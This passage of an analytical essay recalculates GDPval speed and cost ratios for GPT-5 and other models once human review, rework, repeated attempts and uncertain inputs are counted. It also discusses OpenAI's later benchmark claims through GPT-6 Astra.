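reviewed ratio = *H* ÷ (*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*)

With GPT-5's figures, this gives

- speed: 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 404 ÷ 360 = 1.12
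- cost: 361 ÷ (0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361) = 361 ÷ 307 = 1.18

An expert who uses GPT-5 this way saves 44 minutes or $54 per task. Of the 360 minutes, 246 go to redoing failed tasks and 109 to reviewing. GPT-5's own running time is just over 1% of the total, so its speed has little effect on the total. If GPT-5 ran twice as fast, the naive ratio would double to 180, while the reviewed ratio would rise only to 1.13. If it cost ten times as much, the naive cost ratio would drop to 47 and the reviewed one to 1.15.

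The cost ratio is slightly better than the speed ratio mainly because the hourly rates differ. The paper's averages imply about $54 for an hour of doing the tasks and $47 for an hour of reviewing. This can happen even though both use the same wage table, for example if the longest tasks belong to better-paid occupations. If both rates were $54 an hour, the cost ratio would be 1.13.

### Four models and repeated attempts

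Patwardhan and colleagues give the same ratios for three older OpenAI models, and add a version in which the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts:

| Model | Win rate | Speed: naive | Speed: one attempt | Speed: repeated attempts | Cost: naive | Cost: one attempt | Cost: repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
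| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The naive and reviewed ratios rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-4o has by far the highest naive ratios because it takes about 74 seconds and costs about 7 cents per task. But an expert who used it would lose time and money, because it succeeds too rarely for the savings to offset the reviews.

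The figures for repeated attempts match the paper's formula for unlimited tries, which simplifies to *H* ÷ ((*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*). On average, GPT-5 would need 2.6 attempts to win and GPT-4o would need eight, with a 109-minute review after each. Few people would keep trying that long. If the expert gave GPT-5 at most two attempts before doing the task by hand, the speed ratio would be 1.21. With up to three attempts, it would be 1.28.

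These figures assume that GPT-5 has a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the model, because a professional would adjust the prompt after a failure and review the next attempt faster. But it could also overestimate the model, since one that fails a task once may well be bad at that kind of task. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always win on 39% of the tasks and always lose on the rest. A second attempt would only add another review, and the speed ratio for two attempts would be 0.94.

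The table includes only OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. However, the researchers ran it through Anthropic's own interface, which handled files better than the API but gave no data on time or tokens. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore use OpenAI's models as stand-ins for leading models in general. If Claude had taken as long as GPT-5, its win-or-tie rate would imply a reviewed speed ratio of about 1.24.

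### How short the human time can get

The time saved per task is *wH* − (*M* + *R*). On average, GPT-5 spares the expert 39% of 404 minutes, or about 158 minutes, but running the model and reviewing its output takes 113 minutes. The 44-minute saving is fairly small compared with either figure, so a moderate error in one of them can eliminate it.

The saving is zero when *H* equals (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*, which for GPT-5 is 291 minutes, 28% below the average the experts reported. If their true average is lower than that, using GPT-5 wastes time. Repeated attempts make the gain or loss bigger but don't move this point, because each attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of avoiding the work.

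Changing one input at a time shows how differently the two ratios react:

| Change | Naive speed ratio | Reviewed speed ratio | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1.12 | 44 |
| Human time of 9.49 hours, the paper's other average | 127 | 1.24 | 109 |
| Human time divided by 1.24 | 73 | 1.04 | 14 |
| Human time of 291 minutes | 65 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Review takes half as long | 90 | 1.32 | 99 |
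| Win rate of 35.5% | 90 | 1.08 | 30 |

The 1.24 comes from APEX-Agents, where experts' estimates averaged 24% more than the times of people who did the tasks. If GDPval's experts overestimated by as much, the time saved would fall by more than two-thirds, but the reviewed ratio would fall by only 7%, from 1.12 to 1.04, so a reader who looks only at the ratio could easily think the error was harmless.

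None of these rows corrects the published ratio. The APEX-Agents tasks were much shorter, and experts who overestimate the time short tasks take may underestimate it for long ones. The 9.49-hour average would be a reason to raise the ratio, but the paper doesn't explain why it gives two averages. The expert times in *Joules-to-GDP* would be a reason to lower it. If their mean is about 4.4 hours, a rough extrapolation from a median, the reviewed ratio would be 0.96.

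As human times increase, the naive ratio can rise without limit, but the reviewed ratio for a single attempt can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.61, or 1.64, because the expert still has to redo 61% of the tasks.

### A remembered time and a logged one

The experts reported *H* themselves, while monitoring software logged *R*. If both had been self-reported and 24% too high, the errors would nearly have cancelled, leaving the ratio at about 1.12. But an error that affects only the remembered time, *H*, isn't offset, so it distorts the ratio.

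The logged time may not be the right one either. The 109 minutes is the time graders took when they first judged a given task. They had to read an unfamiliar request and its files, rank two or more deliverables and write detailed reasons for their choice. Someone who had set the task would already know the files and have only one deliverable to read. If that person needed half as long, the speed ratio would be 1.32.

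Real reviews could also take longer. A grader only has to decide which deliverable is better, but a lawyer who signs a contract is responsible for every clause in it and may want to check them all. GPT-5 would stop saving time if a review took more than 153 minutes, which is 40% longer than the graders needed.

The formula charges for review only when an AI does the work, although human work often gets a review too. Adding 109 minutes to every human deliverable, including those that replace a failed AI attempt, gives

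513 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 513) = 1.20

The calculation has to include a review of the replacements too. Leaving it out would give a ratio of 1.43, but would assume that people skip the review whenever they have tried GPT-5 first.

The formula also counts every human deliverable as usable. If one in ten had to be redone, each usable deliverable would take 449 minutes on average, and the speed ratio would be 1.16.

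### A doubled wage

Doubling the hourly wage raises the naive cost ratio from 474 to 948 but leaves the reviewed ratio at 1.18, because the original work, the review and the rework are all paid at that wage.

An error in the wage has little effect on the reviewed cost ratio only if the reviewer earns as much as the person doing the task. GDPval's wages are probably too low for its experienced experts, but that hardly changes the ratio as long as the reviewers are equally experienced. If a senior partner on twice the pay has to review the AI's work, the ratio falls to 0.92, and using GPT-5 costs more than not using it. If someone on half the pay can review it, the ratio rises to 1.37.

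An error in the human time doesn't cancel like this, because the reported duration is used in the figures for doing the original work and redoing it, but not in the figure for reviewing it.

### What happens to a losing deliverable

The win rate may be the least certain input, since it stands in for the chance that a client could use the work. The paper defines *w* as how often graders rated the AI's deliverable better than the expert's, and gives 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI's later announcement of GPT-5.2 lists 35.5% clear wins for GPT-5 and 38.8% wins or ties, so the 39.0% is probably closer to a count that includes ties. Including ties makes sense, because an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as a human's. With clear wins alone, the speed ratio is 1.08.

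Accepting work that is good enough but not as good as the expert's changes the ratio much more. When other experts rated a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's about 48% of the time and "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time. They preferred the AI's version the other 23% of the time, which is about as often as graders usually disagreed with one another.

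If a client would accept everything except the bad and catastrophic work, about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables would be usable, and the reviewed speed ratio would be 2.2. No plausible error in the human time would change the ratio that much. The 82% is probably somewhat too high, because a second review of GPT-5's wins would presumably have changed some to losses.

The formula also assumes that the expert discards a failed draft and starts again. METR's estimates of the time needed to repair AI-written code suggest that a failed draft can still save time. If fixing a failed GPT-5 deliverable took half as long as doing the task from scratch, the speed ratio would be 1.7.

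The cost of catastrophic errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, could outweigh the $54 saving, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that their analysis leaves it out. Their experts put about 3% of the losses in this category, which is roughly 1.8% of all deliverables. If reviewers missed one in ten of these errors, an average cost of about $30,000 per missed error would cancel the saving. That is a large sum for an error in a sales presentation, but not for a medical or legal one.

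### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Patwardhan and colleagues divide the average human time by the average AI time, which can give a different result from averaging the ratios for each task. Suppose a person takes 60 minutes on one task and 600 on another, and an AI takes 1 minute on the first and 20 on the second. The ratios for the two tasks are 60 and 30, which average 45. Dividing the average human time of 330 minutes by the average AI time of 10.5 minutes gives about 31.

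The ratio of averages is better for calculating what a firm saves on a whole batch of work, and it gives more weight to long tasks. The average of ratios better describes the typical task, but a few tasks that the AI finishes in seconds can inflate it.

Using averages causes another problem in the reviewed ratio. The paper's formula for a single task uses that task's win rate and human time, but its published results follow from the overall averages. These give the correct time spent redoing failed tasks only if win rates are unrelated to task length. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so a disproportionate share of failures occurs on the tasks that take longest to redo.

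The paper doesn't publish the data for each task, but two invented tasks show how much this could matter. Their average human time and win rate are the same as GPT-5's, and each AI attempt and review takes 113.5 minutes:

| | Short task | Long task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 120 min | 688 min | 404 min |
| Win rate | 55% | 23% | 39% |
| Expected time to redo failures | 54 min | 530 min | 292 min |
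| Total time with AI | 167 min | 643 min | 405 min |

The published method would give 246 minutes for the redoing and a speed ratio of 1.12, which is a gain. Here, the redoing actually takes 292 minutes, and the ratio of averages is 1.00, which is no change. The ratios for the two tasks are 0.72 and 1.07, and their average is 0.89, which is a loss.

The real relationship between length and win rate may be weaker than in this example, and reviewing a short task probably takes less time than reviewing a long one. Still, the published speed ratios are likely to be somewhat too high, even if every expert reported the right time. OpenAI could find the size of the error without timing anyone by calculating the expected time for each task before averaging.

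### OpenAI's later claims

In December 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as experts, but it reported no new measurements of how long people take. It based its speed and cost estimates on "historical metrics", which may mean the old expert times, records of how fast the model runs, or both.

If the 404 minutes and the 109-minute review still apply, GPT-5.2's roughly 37 minutes per task and its 70.9% rate of wins and ties give a reviewed ratio of

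404 ÷ (37 + 109 + 0.291 × 404) = 1.53

GPT-5.2 took about eight times as long as GPT-5, but using it would have saved considerably more time. When only clear wins are counted, which made up 49.8% of comparisons, its ratio is 1.16, compared with 1.08 for GPT-5 on the same basis.

OpenAI's next announcements kept GDPval but dropped the comparison of speed and cost with experts. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model won or tied 83.0% of comparisons, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9%. The GPT-5.5 announcement also gives another estimate of human time, a median of 20 hours for the tasks in a coding benchmark. It reports that OpenAI's finance team finished reviewing 24,771 tax forms two weeks sooner than the year before, which is a difference in elapsed time.

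OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's speed with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of with people. On a set of computer-use tasks, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran Astra on GDPval's tasks and counted 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Turns are the steps in which a model acts or responds, and they can't be converted into minutes without knowing how long each one takes.

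OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued at the launch that customers should look at the price per task, not per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge). TechRepublic explains that an expensive model that gets a job right the first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs many retries and human corrections. The reviewed ratio uses the same reasoning, but calculating it requires a human time and a review time, and none of these announcements reports a new measurement of either on GDPval's tasks.

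Reusing the old figures becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because the size of the saving depends more on the baseline. With GPT-5.5's win rate and the original review time, the reviewed speed ratio would be at most 2.4, reached only if the model took no time. Dividing the human time by 1.24 would cut that ratio by 13%, compared with 7% for GPT-5. For an instant model that never lost, the ratio would be the human time divided by the review time, or 3.7, and the same correction would cut it by the full 19%. An overestimated baseline is still unlikely to turn the saving into a loss, because the break-even human time falls to about 128 minutes for an instant model with GPT-5.5's win rate.
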